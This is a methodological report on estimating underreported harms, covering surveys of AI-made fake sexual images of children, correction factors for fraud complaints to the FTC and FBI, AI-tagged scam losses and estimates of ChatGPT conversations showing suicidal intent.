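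The surveys also asked whom children had told, but the published figures leave out AI images. The figures cover seven other forms of abuse in 21 countries and count cases rather than children. On average, children had told no one in 41% of cases, a friend in 23%, a brother or sister in 11% and their mother or a female carer in 11%.

Very few cases reached the police. The national figures average about 0.8%, which would imply a correction factor of about 120. But UNICEF Innocenti describes these figures in one place as shares of all cases and in another as shares of the cases that children had told someone about. If the second description is right, the police learned of about 0.5% of all cases, and the factor would be about 210. Neither factor is a good guide to AI images, because a fake that circulates around a school may be more likely to reach an adult than an unwanted message that only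 the child sees.

Missing answers could also change the results. For Brazil, Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm Brazil media FAQ* (2026) says children told no one in 34% of cases, while UNICEF Innocenti gives 43%. The two figures cover slightly different forms of abuse, but that alone is unlikely to explain the nine-point gap. Both figures could be correct if children gave no clear answer in about a fifth of cases and only UNICEF Innocenti's calculation left those cases out.

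The child-protection organisation Thorn ran another survey of young people. Among minors who had experienced an online sexual interaction, one in five had told no one, 87% had turned to online tools afterwards, and 46% had turned to offline support. Platforms may therefore have traces of many cases that the police never see.

### Worry and experience

Surveys often ask people whether they worry about AI, which is easier to answer than whether AI has harmed them. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) found that, on average across ten of the Disrupting Harm countries, 26% of children worried about people using AI to make fake sexual images, 34% about scams and 15% about AI giving them bad advice. The share who worried about fake sexual images was about 13 times the share who said this had happened to them in the past year (2.0%).

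Worry seems to depend partly on how much people know about AI. Most of the 23% of children who gave no opinion or said they didn't know had never used it. The share worried about bad advice ranged from 5% to 41% between countries, which is unlikely to reflect differences in the quality of the advice. Girls and boys were almost equally worried, but this can't show whether they are equally likely to be harmed. No correction factor can turn rates of worry into rates of harm, because many people who worry have never been harmed and some who have been harmed may not worry.

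The brief doesn't report how many children had experienced scams or bad advice, and its figures on AI use show that this would be hard to measure. About 38% of children had used AI, and 11% of those had asked it for advice about something that worried them. That is about 4% of all children, or 42 in a survey of 1,000. If the advice harmed one in ten of them, the survey would include only about four children who had been harmed.

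Surveys of such a harm should first ask about exposure. If researchers ask all 1,000 children whether AI advice harmed them and 1% say yes by mistake, they will get about ten mistaken yeses and four true ones. If they ask only the 42 who sought advice, they should expect less than one mistaken yes. A child who never sought advice could still be counted as a victim, but only by answering both questions wrongly.

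This filter doesn't work for people harmed by someone else's use of AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* describes a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used the app, so a survey of its users would have reached the perpetrators but not the victims. Researchers studying fake images need a sample of the whole population. The Disrupting Harm surveys come close to this in Brazil, where 95% of children aged 12 to 17 use the internet. But UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* notes that the results do not represent children who are offline. Those children could still appear in a fake image.

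### What victims cannot know

A child who doesn't know that a fake image of her exists will honestly answer "no" in a survey, and more privacy or a better question would not change her answer. Suppose that 60% of the children shown in fake images know about them, and that 70% of those who know disclose it in a survey. The survey's sensitivity is then 42%. Perfect privacy could raise it to at most 60%. A second interview would miss the same children unless they had found out in the meantime.

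Researchers therefore have to decide which children to count. UNICEF Innocenti argues that making such an image violates a child's rights even if the child never learns of it, which would mean counting every child depicted. A study of distress or bullying could reasonably count only the children who know about the images, and a survey can estimate only that number.

Other AI harms leave victims with different gaps in their knowledge.

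| Harm | What the person can usually describe | What needs another source |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual image | Seeing it or hearing about it | Images the person never learned of, and how someone made them |
| Wrong advice from a chatbot | What they asked, what they did and what happened next | Whether the advice was wrong |
| Unfair automated decision | That a lender or employer refused them | Whether a model decided, and whether it made a mistake |
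| Call from a cloned voice | Who the caller claimed to be and what they wanted | Whether the voice was synthetic |

Researchers could sometimes use records to fill in information missing from survey answers, which is harder to do in abuse research. Chatbot conversations often leave a written record, which respondents could agree to share so that experts could judge the advice. For loans, researchers could ask people whether a lender had refused them and then, with their consent, ask the lender whether a model was involved in the decision.

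People can also wrongly blame AI. A young woman from Montenegro told the Disrupting Harm interviewers that she had received an altered picture with her face on someone else's body. UNICEF Innocenti includes her account in a passage on AI images, but someone could have made such a picture with ordinary editing software. The difference matters little to the victim, but it affects survey estimates of how much harm AI has added. Children who don't know what AI is would find it especially hard to say whether it was used, and there were many such children in the countries where the fewest children used AI.

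AI incident databases can repeat such errors on a larger scale. The OECD's *AI-Facilitated Sexual Violence Against Children in Brazil* (2026) is an entry in its incident monitor about the Brazilian survey. The automatically written summary says that 19% of children, about three million, had experienced at least one of the nine forms of abuse, and it describes AI as a means of manipulating images and enabling abuse. But only about 30 of the 188 affected children in the survey said that anyone had used AI to make images of them. Using the 19% as an estimate of harm from AI would therefore overstate the survey's figure about sixfold. A count of the monitor's entries would include the whole survey as one incident.

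### Asking whether people know a victim

Some surveys avoid personal questions by asking whether respondents know a victim. The answers can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is, because many people may know the same victim. If five pupils in a school of 1,000 are victims, and a different 60 pupils know about each one, then 30% of the school knows a victim, although only 0.5% are victims.

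Researchers can try to correct for this by asking each person how many victims they know of and dividing by the number of people they know. In this school, pupils know of 0.3 victims each on average. If each pupil knows 200 others, the estimated prevalence is 0.3 ÷ 200, or 0.15%. This is less than a third of the true rate, because most of each victim's acquaintances have not heard what happened. The correction would work only if everyone knew which of their acquaintances were victims, which is least likely for harms that people hide.

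### Harms that change between surveys

Adults can describe abuse that happened decades ago, and surveys can ask about it in the same way for years. Most AI harms are too new for that. The first round of Disrupting Harm surveys, mainly in 2020 and 2021, had no question on AI images, so there is nothing to compare with the 2024 and 2025 results on them. To keep the two rounds otherwise comparable, UNICEF Innocenti left AI images out of its main total of 20 million affected children in 21 countries, so that total excludes children whose only experience was a fake AI image.

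Even a new question can soon be out of date. The researchers asked children whether they had used AI, with examples including Bing Chat and DALL-E, and a child who used newer products might not have understood the question. Naming products helps people understand a question, but the names have to change between surveys. A question that describes what the product does, with current examples in a separate sentence, would probably be better because its main wording could stay the same.

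### Mistaken answers about rare harms

Mistaken yeses inflate estimates most when a harm is rare, and some of the rates for fake AI images are very low. In Pakistan, 1.2% of children said that someone had made fake AI images of them. Suppose that everyone affected said yes, and that 1% of the others did so by mistake. The correction formula then gives:

(0.012 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.002 ÷ 0.99 = 0.2%

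Of about 12 children who said yes, 10 would have been mistaken, and the national estimate would fall from 280,000 to about 50,000. The table repeats the calculation for other countries and for a lower rate of mistakes.

| | Said yes | True rate if 0.5% of others say yes by mistake | True rate if 1% do | Share of yeses mistaken at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 22% |
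| Brazil | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 33% |
| Average of nine countries | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 50% |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 71% |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 83% |

These figures show only the possible effect of mistakes. In Armenia, Serbia and Montenegro together, about 16 of 3,000 children said yes. A 1% rate of mistakes would have produced about 30 yeses even if no child had been affected, so mistakes were probably rarer than 1% in those countries. They could have been more common elsewhere, particularly where fewer children knew what AI was.

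Only about 0.1% of children in Pakistan said that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission. Children who tapped answers at random would have said yes to that question as often as to the one about AI, so random tapping can't explain the 1.2% who said yes about AI. Some children may have misunderstood the question about AI and counted a harmless edited photo. Others may have been willing to disclose a fake image but not a real one, in which case their answers about AI would be true and the 0.1% would be too low.

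Survey estimates can also be too low, because some affected children conceal the harm or don't know about it. The survey estimates imply that about 1.9% of the 59 million children in the nine countries were affected. If 0.5% of unaffected children said yes by mistake and all affected children said yes, the true total would be about 820,000. If only half of the affected children said yes, with the same rate of mistakes, it would be about 1.6 million. The published estimate of 1.1 million lies between the two, but no measurement of either error shows whether it is too high or too low.

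Careless answers are probably a greater risk in online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Some people rush through the questions, and others may claim an experience because they think it will qualify them for another paid survey. The answer options also affect how many false yeses a survey records. On the five-point scale in the Disrupting Harm surveys, someone who answers at random has an 80% chance of choosing something other than "never", which counts as a yes. If 1.25% of respondents answered at random, they would add one percentage point to the share of yeses. With a plain yes-or-no question, they would add about 0.6 points.

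Researchers can check for careless answers by telling respondents to choose a particular answer, timing how long they take, or asking about an event that can't have happened, such as harm from an invented product. If five people in 1,000 report the impossible event, careless answers may be adding about half a percentage point to the rates reported for real harms. These checks wouldn't detect people who read carefully but misunderstood a question. Excluding everyone who fails a check could also remove victims who read slowly or were tired, so researchers should publish the results with and without those respondents.

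### A design for surveys of AI harm

A better survey would ask about specific events first and the role of AI later. For fake images, the first question could be "In the past 12 months, have you seen or heard about a sexual picture or video that was faked to look like you?" Anyone who said yes would answer questions about how they found out, whether the picture or video spread and why they think someone used AI. "Not sure" should be a separate answer at each step, so researchers can show how much the result depends on uncertain cases.

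Respondents should answer privately on a screen, with recorded audio for those who find reading difficult. An interviewer should stay near enough to explain a question but not be able to see the answers. *Surveying Children And Young People On Sensitive Topics* (2025) advises using trained staff and methods designed for the age group. It adds that nearly all participants who become distressed still think such questions are important to ask.

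The most useful addition would be follow-up interviews with some of the people who say yes. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 respondents (2%) say someone has made a fake sexual image of them, and trained interviewers speak to a random 100 of the 200. Of those 100, 60 describe an event that fits the definition, 25 describe something else and 15 are too vague to classify. Between 60% and 75% of the yes answers are then correct, so the estimate falls from 2% to between 1.2% and 1.5%. Researchers don't need to know the survey's specificity for this calculation. Interviewers should ask what happened but never ask to see an image of a child, because viewing it would repeat the violation and could be illegal.

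This follow-up removes mistaken yeses, but it can't find victims who said no. To find them, researchers also need to reinterview some of the other 9,800 people, preferably using a different survey mode. If five out of 1,000 disclose an event that fits the definition and happened before the first survey, about 49 people in the full sample probably said no even though it had happened to them. Adding them raises the estimate to between 1.7% and 2.0%. Because the estimate of 49 is based on only five people, chance alone could put the number missed anywhere from about 16 to 114. The second interview would still miss people who stay silent twice and people who don't know about the image.

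A sample of 10,000 would allow useful results by sex. If the true rate were 2% for both girls and boys, the margin of error for each would be about 0.4 percentage points. Splitting each sex into two equal age groups would raise it to about 0.55 points. For harms that affect users, researchers could interview extra people from the groups that use AI most, as the Australian study did with young people, and then weight the results to match the population.

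In later rounds, researchers should keep the main questions unchanged and add a section on new kinds of harm. If they have to change the wording, they can give a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new one. Any difference between the halves then comes from the wording or chance rather than a change in the harm.

The survey should ask everyone affected whom they told, and whether they reported the harm to the police, a platform or another organisation. Even this large survey could not measure rare kinds of report well. If 1% of victims report to the police, only about one of 120 confirmed victims would have done so, and the correction factor could be anywhere from about 22 to more than 4,000. Reports to platforms may be common enough to measure, so researchers could compare victims' answers with company records.

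## Fraud complaints multiplied by survey reporting rates

Officials who study fraud already publish totals corrected for unreported cases. People aged 60 or over in the United States reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, estimates that their actual losses were between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion. The range is so wide because of a single assumption about how many people report very large losses.

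### Whom victims complain to

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) analysed surveys that the FTC sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% of victims had complained to someone beyond their family and friends, a share that was stable across the three surveys. But only 4.8% had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that takes complaints about companies. The table shows the correction factor each rate would imply.

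| Victims complained to | Share of victims | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone beyond family and friends | 45% | 2.2 |
| A seller or manufacturer | 30% | 3.3 |
| A bank, card company or other payment service | 12% | 8.3 |
| A government body or Better Business Bureau | 4.8% | 21 |
| A state or federal agency | Under 1% | Over 100 |

An analyst therefore has to use a reporting rate that covers the same agencies as the complaint records. Multiplying one federal agency's complaints by 21 would leave out most victims, because more than half of the people who complained to any government body went to a local one.

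The reporting rate also depends on the type of fraud. Around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product did. Estimating the number of victims would therefore mean multiplying complaints by about 5 for debt-relief fraud and by more than 100 for weight-loss fraud. Using 21 for both would overstate debt-relief fraud about fourfold and miss at least four fifths of the weight-loss cases.

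Most of the losses in these surveys are small. In 2017, the median loss among victims who gave an amount was $100, and three quarters of them had lost $250 or less. The surveys also miss people who never realised they had been defrauded.

### Complaints compared with lists of victims

In *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior?*, Raval (2016) used customer records instead of relying on victims' answers. The records came from four cases in which government agencies had taken action against a company. He compared the customers with the people who had complained, using Consumer Sentinel, a database in which the FTC combines the complaints it receives with those from other agencies and some made to Better Business Bureaus.

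| Case | What the company did | Victims | Complaints | Reporting rate | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Not disclosed | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.035% | 2,900 |
| Ideal Financial | Took money from loan applicants' bank accounts | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| WinFixer | Sold software to fix computer problems it had invented | 304,493 | 1,062 | 0.35% | 290 |
| Platinum Trust | Allegedly sold credit cards that worked only in its own shop | 69,576 | 510 | 0.73% | 140 |

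The rates here come from Raval's counts. His text gives rates for Ideal Financial and WinFixer that are ten times lower, apparently by mistake.

All four rates are far below Anderson's 4.8%. Some people in the company records may not have noticed a small charge, or may have believed that the software worked. Those people would not have told a survey about a fraud either. The highest rate is 21 times the lowest, so any average depends on how the analyst weights the cases. Weighting them equally gives a reporting rate of 0.30% and a correction factor of about 340. Pooling all the victims gives a rate of 0.05% and a factor of about 2,000, because Case B then has the most weight.

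Even these rates could be too high for fraud in general. Complaints help agencies decide which companies to investigate, so frauds that nobody complains about are less likely to lead to a court case and a list of victims. Follow-up studies of documented abuse have the same weakness, because they use cases that somebody had already discovered.

### Communities that complain less

Raval also used the lists to compare reporting rates between communities. He didn't know each person's race or education, so he used the make-up of their zip code. The table compares complaints per victim in three kinds of area with those in areas with the smallest share of the same group, adjusted for other characteristics of the area.

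| Case | At least 75% Black residents | At least 75% Hispanic residents | Over 60% college graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | 26% lower | 41% lower | 35% higher |
| Ideal Financial | 50% lower | 33% lower | 26% higher |
| Platinum Trust | 81% lower | 30% lower | 52% higher |
| WinFixer | 28% lower | 34% lower | 28% higher |

Only the Hispanic result for Platinum Trust was not statistically significant. The consistency is notable because the companies ran different kinds of fraud.

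Black communities can file more fraud complaints per resident because they have many more victims of some frauds, even though each victim is less likely to complain. Across all Consumer Sentinel complaints from 2012 to 2015, areas where more than 75% of residents were Black had a complaint rate 25% higher than areas with few Black residents. In the two cases involving loan applicants, Raval found that victims were four to six times as common in entirely Black areas as in areas with almost no Black residents. A higher complaint rate is therefore not enough to show that Black communities report fraud more readily.

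Anderson's surveys also show that more educated victims were more likely to complain, but they provide less support for the other gaps. Latinos complained less than other groups, but the differences between racial and ethnic groups were not statistically significant overall. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys have far fewer victims than Raval's lists and many of the complaints they count were made to sellers. Raval's results also describe areas rather than individuals, so the people who complain least in a mostly Black area may not be its Black residents.

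Complaints are still a guide to where fraud happens, but a weak one. In all four cases, areas with more victims had more complaints. A victim rate one standard deviation higher (a measure of typical variation between areas) went with a complaint rate 13% to 17% higher.

### The estimate for Americans over 60

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2020) is a later version of this research. It covers nine cases, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). The reporting rate averaged 2.0% in cases where victims' average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. The four earlier rates were all below 1%, so the 2.0% average probably combines very different cases.

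The FTC used these two rates to estimate older people's losses in 2024. It first grouped all losses in Consumer Sentinel by size. It estimated that people aged 60 or over accounted for 22% of losses under $1,000, 28% of those from $1,000 to $10,000, and 43% of larger ones. It then divided their losses in each group by an assumed reporting rate.

| Size of loss | Reported by older people | Upper estimate | Lower estimate |
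|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.03 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion | ÷ 2.0% = $1.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.22 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $3.3 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $5.07 billion | ÷ 6.7% = $75.7 billion | ÷ 100% = $5.1 billion |
| Total | $5.3 billion | $80.7 billion | $10.1 billion |

The FTC's published range is $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The small difference at the top comes from rounding in the published inputs.

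The two estimates differ only in the third row. For the upper estimate, the FTC assumes that people who lose $10,000 or more report at the same rate as those who lose a few thousand, and for the lower, that all of them report. No direct evidence supports either assumption, because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more. Only 13% of the people who reported a loss had lost that much, but their losses make up 93% of all the money reported lost.

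The truth almost certainly lies between the two. Some people must be too ashamed to report losing their savings, and others may not know where to report it. In a survey by AARP, an American organisation for older people, 14% of fraud victims had reported to the FBI or the FTC. The total for 2024 would be about $41 billion if people who lost $10,000 or more reported at that rate, and about $15 billion if half of them reported.

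Some evidence suggests that people report large losses to the authorities more often. Relatives and carers filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 or over, and for all age groups the median loss was higher in reports filed by relatives and carers than in those people filed for themselves. But this could also be because relatives only find out about a fraud when a lot of money has gone.

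Less than half of the increase above the headline figure comes from counting more of the reports that already exist. The headline figure for older people's reported losses in 2024 is $2.4 billion, but the calculation starts from $5.3 billion, about 2.2 times as much. The larger figure adds complaints passed on by the FBI and reports from people who didn't give their age. The FTC assumes that these people have the same ages as others who lost similar amounts. The upper estimate is 34 times the headline figure, but only a factor of about 15 corrects for people who didn't report.

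### The estimate for 2025

The range for 2025 is $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) and *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026). *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) gives a lower end of $13.5 billion but the same upper end, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

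If the FTC used the same method as before, the gap between the two ends of the range implies that the calculation included about $7.6 billion in reported losses of $10,000 or more, up from $5.1 billion. That is an increase of about half, while the headline figure rose by only a quarter. Applying a fixed reporting rate doesn't change how fast losses grow, so the reported losses used in the calculation must have grown faster than the headline figure. More complaints from the FBI could explain this, as could a change in the estimated ages of people who didn't state their age.

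The estimate depends heavily on a very small number of people with large losses. In 2025, losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports but 70% of the money, according to Almazora (2026), in *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*. There were 6,769 such reports. If only 6.7% of these losses were reported, about 101,000 older people would have lost that much. That is a little over one in 1,000 Americans of that age, so a general survey of 10,000 older people would find about a dozen of them. Surveys of ordinary size therefore can't measure the reporting rate for these large losses, which affects the estimate most.

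Easier reporting may explain part of the long-term rise in reported losses. The FTC cites research finding that a redesign of its reporting website substantially increased complaints, especially among older people. The FTC told Congress in March 2026 that Apple, LinkedIn and the payment service Zelle now link to that website. However, easier reporting should also increase reports of small losses. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of reports from older people rose by 39% for losses under $10,000 and by 351% for losses over $100,000. Large losses have therefore probably become more common, unless victims of large losses in particular have become more willing to report them.

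### Rates for people applied to money

The FTC's reporting rates measure the share of victims who report, but the FTC uses them to scale up reported dollar losses. This works only if, within each group, people who report have lost as much on average as people who don't. If those with the largest losses report more often, the calculation overestimates total losses.

Suppose that 900 people lose $20,000 each and 100 people lose $500,000 each, for a total of $68 million. If 5% of the first group and 30% of the second report their losses, the agency receives reports from 75 people, or 7.5% of the victims, with losses of $15.9 million. Dividing those losses by 7.5% gives $212 million, over three times the true total. Dividing each group's reported losses by its own reporting rate would give the right answer, $18 million plus $50 million.

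The same principle applies to groups of people as well as sizes of loss:

estimated total = sum of (reported amount ÷ reporting rate) over every combination of group and loss size

The next table illustrates this with numbers of victims. The numbers of complaints are invented, and the reporting rates for areas with few Black residents are the FTC's. The rates for mostly Black areas are set 40% lower, which is within the range that Raval found.

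| Area and loss | Complaints | Reporting rate | Correction factor | Estimated victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few Black residents, under $1,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 50 | 10,000 |
| Few Black residents, $1,000 or more | 134 | 6.7% | 15 | 2,000 |
| Mostly Black, under $1,000 | 60 | 1.2% | 83 | 5,000 |
| Mostly Black, $1,000 or more | 40 | 4.0% | 25 | 1,000 |

Mostly Black areas account for 23% of the complaints but a third of the estimated victims. Multiplying all complaints by a single factor, about 41 here, would give the same total but misstate who the victims are, as in the earlier example of women and men. It would halve the estimate for small losses in mostly Black areas and nearly triple the estimate for large losses elsewhere.

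The calculation assumes that the gap between communities is the same for small and large losses, but nobody has measured whether it is. The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap. With the 26% gap from Case B, mostly Black areas would have 29% of the victims, and with the 81% gap from Platinum Trust, they would have 61%. An analyst should publish results for several plausible gaps.

The evidence does not yet justify a separate factor for age. Anderson found no significant relationship between victims' age and whether they complained, and Raval's results for areas with older populations went in different directions in different cases. Older people were 14% less likely than younger adults to report losing money in 2025, but this could mean either that they were less likely to lose money or that they were less likely to report it.

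### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI also collects complaints about online crime, and in its report for 2025 it tagged those that mention AI. Puresource News puts the losses in these complaints at $893 million, of which older people reported $352 million. The $893 million is about 4% of all losses reported to the FBI that year, which AARP puts at $20.9 billion.

A tag of this kind records what the victim believed or noticed. People can discover that a call was fraudulent without learning whether the voice was synthetic. HousingWire reports that older victims claimed more than $5 million in losses in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which the caller imitates a relative in trouble. In an investment scam, the victim may not notice that AI wrote the messages or produced the video of a celebrity recommending the scheme. Other people may blame AI for an ordinary fraud because they have read about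 deepfakes.

Correcting the tagged complaints therefore takes two more quantities besides the reporting rate:

victims of AI fraud = tagged complaints × share correctly tagged ÷ share of AI cases in which victims notice the AI ÷ reporting rate

Suppose 1,000 complaints mention AI, and AI was actually involved in 80% of them. Suppose also that victims notice AI in a quarter of the cases that involve it, and that 10% of victims report. The estimate is then 1,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ÷ 0.1, or 32,000 victims. The estimate falls to 16,000 if victims notice AI in half of cases and rises to 80,000 if they notice it in a tenth, and knowing the reporting rate exactly would not reduce this uncertainty.

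### An estimate of 1.24 million victims

For deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues started from a broader count, complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud. They multiplied it by about 20 to reach 1.24 million victims, which implies roughly 62,000 complaints. That factor corresponds to a reporting rate of about 5%, close to the 4.8% that Anderson found for complaints to government bodies and Better Business Bureaus combined.

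That rate fits these complaints badly. The typical victim in Anderson's latest survey, conducted in 2017, had lost $100. Older people who complained to the FBI about fraud involving cryptocurrency in 2025 had lost an average of about $103,000, based on HousingWire's figures of 42,271 complaints and $4.35 billion. If people report large losses more often, multiplying by 20 gives too high an estimate. But 20 could also be too low, because the 4.8% includes complaints to local police and Better Business Bureaus, which the FBI may never see.

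| Reporting rate | Where it comes from | Victims implied by 62,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | FTC's lower estimate, losses of $10,000 or more | 62,000 |
| 14% | AARP, reports to the FBI or FTC | 440,000 |
| 6.7% | Raval, average losses over $1,000 | 930,000 |
| 5% | Mengesha and colleagues | 1,240,000 |
| Under 1% | Anderson, state or federal agencies | Over 6,200,000 |

The first row is unlikely because some victims of large frauds certainly don't report them, and the last is unlikely because its rate comes mostly from people who lost very little. The second and third rows are better guides, although Raval's rate covers complaints to many organisations and AARP's includes the FTC. They suggest that the estimate of 1.24 million for cryptocurrency investment fraud is more likely to be too high than too low. Being confident of this would require a direct measurement.

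The figure has a larger problem as an estimate of deepfake scams, because it counts every victim of this kind of fraud, whether or not the scammer used a deepfake. AI accounted for only 4% of the losses reported to the FBI. If it played a part in the same share of cases, the 1.24 million would shrink to about 53,000. That is probably too low, since many victims can't recognise AI. Uncertainty about how many cases involved AI therefore spans a factor of more than 20. Combined with the range of possible reporting rates, the total uncertainty could easily exceed a factor of 100, the point beyond which Mengesha and colleagues themselves advise giving no estimate.

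The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) starts from the $893 million in tagged complaints and estimates that losses to AI-enabled fraud in 2025 were $6.3 billion, about seven times as much. It also raises reported cryptocurrency losses from $11.4 billion to $80.7 billion, and puts the total for all losses reported to the FBI at $148.2 billion, also about sevenfold increases. The group therefore seems to use one factor for every kind of fraud, equivalent to a reporting rate of 14%.

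A factor of seven is more plausible for large losses than a factor of 20. Multiplying the reported cryptocurrency losses by 20 would give $228 billion, well above the group's estimate for all online crime. The two results could be reconciled if victims who don't report lose much less than those who do, but then a factor of seven would also overstate the money lost. The $6.3 billion estimate corrects only for fraud that victims didn't report. It relies on victims' own judgement of whether AI was involved, so it leaves out everyone who complained without realising that the scammer had used it.

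AI did not necessarily cause all of the $6.3 billion in harm, either, since a scammer who clones a voice might have deceived some of the same people without AI. Adding the $6.3 billion to the $148.2 billion would also count losses twice, because the larger figure is about seven times all the losses reported to the FBI, including those in the tagged complaints. The press release nevertheless describes AI-enabled fraud as adding "another" $6.3 billion.

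Adding different agencies' totals would also count some losses twice, because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes that the agencies have no common definition of a scam and no government-wide estimate. In April 2025 it recommended creating both. The FBI and FTC have raised concerns, including that agencies have different legal powers and duties, but the GAO stands by its recommendations.

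Raval's method could provide the missing rate. When investigators seize the records of a fake trading platform, they could compare its customer list with the complaints the FBI received, separately for different sizes of loss. The resulting rate would be specific to this kind of fraud and to complaints made to the FBI. The same records might also contain the scammers' videos, scripts and software accounts, which could show how many victims encountered a deepfake and how many of those mentioned AI in their complaints.

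## Company records and compulsory reports

The customer lists that investigators seize from fraudulent companies include victims who never complained. Chatbot companies often have a similar record of their own users because they store the conversations. Abuse researchers rarely have such a record. For some other AI harms, companies must by law report what happened, whether or not a victim comes forward.

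### Signs of suicidal intent on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users are in more than one group.

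To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and used a system that flags matching conversations. The company acknowledges that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms, and that small changes in measurement can change the results a lot. It doesn't give the rate of false alarms or missed cases.

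The table applies the earlier correction formula to the 0.15%, assuming that the system finds 60% of affected users and that OpenAI had not already corrected the figure.

| Unaffected users flagged by mistake | True share of users | People, out of 800 million | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.23% | 1.9 million | 7% |
| 0.05% | 0.17% | 1.3 million | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.7 million | 67% |

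Converting the weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to over 60 million, if they were different each week. The figure also measures exposure rather than harm, since many of these people probably had suicidal thoughts before they opened ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

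Later company figures mostly describe how people use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues note that by May 2026 there was no comparable percentage for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) presents aggregated usage data, which shows that a company can publish data on exposure without releasing anyone's conversations. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, described in 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), puts their average use at under 15 minutes a day and says that fewer than 2% had used ChatGPT for over three hours without stopping. Neither set of figures shows how many users came to harm.

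### Poor responses in those conversations

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% in the estimate described earlier, in which poor chatbot responses became more numerous but fell as a share of conversations. They counted a response as poor if it encouraged, or failed to discourage, an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of these users were American, and ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of the web traffic to the main chatbots. From these figures, they estimated that all chatbots together had about 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

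The researchers assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. They took the share of poor responses from OpenAI's tests of successive models. The table reconstructs the calculation on the assumption that the number of users grew steadily within each year.

| Period | Conversations | Share with a poor response | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.0 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
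| January to July 2025 | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

The three periods of 2025 add up to about 12 million conversations and 4 million poor responses, as in the published estimate.

The yearly totals don't show a reversal during 2025. On these assumptions, poor responses rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to 650,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

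The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The 0.15% from October 2025 also applied throughout 2024 and 2025.
- American users were like ChatGPT users elsewhere, and users of other chatbots were like them too.
- Other chatbots responded as well or as badly as ChatGPT, and improved at the same time.
- Each chatbot's share of web traffic matched its share of users.
- Each affected user had one relevant conversation a week, with the default model.
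- Responses in OpenAI's tests were typical of real conversations.

The last assumption is the weakest, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce a bad response and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If the real share of poor responses was a tenth as high in every period, the totals would fall to 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same.

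The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, but clinicians who compared responses from the older GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If the rate of poor responses fell by 52% from August 2025 onwards, the total for 2025 would be about 5.2 million. December would account for about 450,000, more than twice the monthly average for 2024, even though harm per conversation had fallen.

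Mengesha and colleagues give a probability of 59% that conversations increased while harm per conversation fell, and 32% that the data are inconclusive. This is too cautious in one respect, because they treat errors in the numbers of conversations and poor responses as independent, although they calculated the second from the first. An error in the number of users would raise or lower both, and would largely cancel out when poor responses are divided by conversations.

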